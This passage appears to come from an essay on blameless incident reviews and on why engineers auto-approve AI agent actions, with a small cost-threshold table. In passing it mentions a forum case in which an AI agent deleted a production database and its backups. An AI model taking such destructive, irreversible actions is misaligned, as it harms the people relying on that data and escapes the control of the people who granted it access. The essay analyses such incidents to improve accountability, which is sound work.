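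Agents make a third evasion possible, because a team that has agreed not to blame people can still write "agent error" and close the review, and nobody will object. That ends the inquiry as early as "engineer error" would have, and it excuses whoever gave the agent its access. Some of those people work at other companies. One commenter in the forum thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below* pointed out that a command to delete a volume and its backups may have been acceptable when its users were people who generally understood the consequences, but that agents looking for a clean start have changed that. Asking why the permission existed leads back to a person or company that can remove it. That person or company should have to explain the decision and fix it, which is accountability even if nobody is punished.

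### What a blameless team might delegate

In the earlier model, a company that stops punishing people lowers K, the engineer's loss from full blame. Suppose K falls from $2,000 to $200 rather than to zero, because even a kind review is embarrassing.

| | Equal blame either way | Approval gives cover |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's threshold, K = $2,000 | $0.60 | $1.61 |
| Engineer's threshold, K = $200 | $0.06 | $0.16 |
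| Company's threshold | $3.00 | $0.20 |

Suppose also that a review takes half a minute and costs 50 cents. At the higher penalty the engineer reviews in both cases, and at the lower one they turn on auto-approval in both. In the right-hand column the company should want auto-approval, because the review caught almost nothing and the engineer kept it only for protection. In the left-hand column the engineer drops a review that was worth $3 to the company. Blameless incident reviews alone would therefore lead engineers to give agents more autonomy, including in some cases where it is unwise.

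The model leaves out the engineer's wish to do good work and the prospect of having to explain the approval to colleagues. Allspaw found that engineers who felt safe were keen to help others avoid the same mistakes. Similarly, in Artinger and colleagues' survey of German managers, those whose teams dealt with failure constructively reported fewer defensive decisions. But those decisions were not about machines, and a team that made fewer of them could give an agent either more freedom or less.

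The changes an incident review makes to the system may matter more than its tone. If the shop makes deletions easy to reverse, even the useful review in the left-hand column costs the company more than it saves, as in the earlier rollback example, so the engineer and the company both want auto-approval for deletions. The shop would find this fix by asking why nobody could undo the deletion. It could ask that even while punishing the engineer, if the engineer were still willing to explain what happened.
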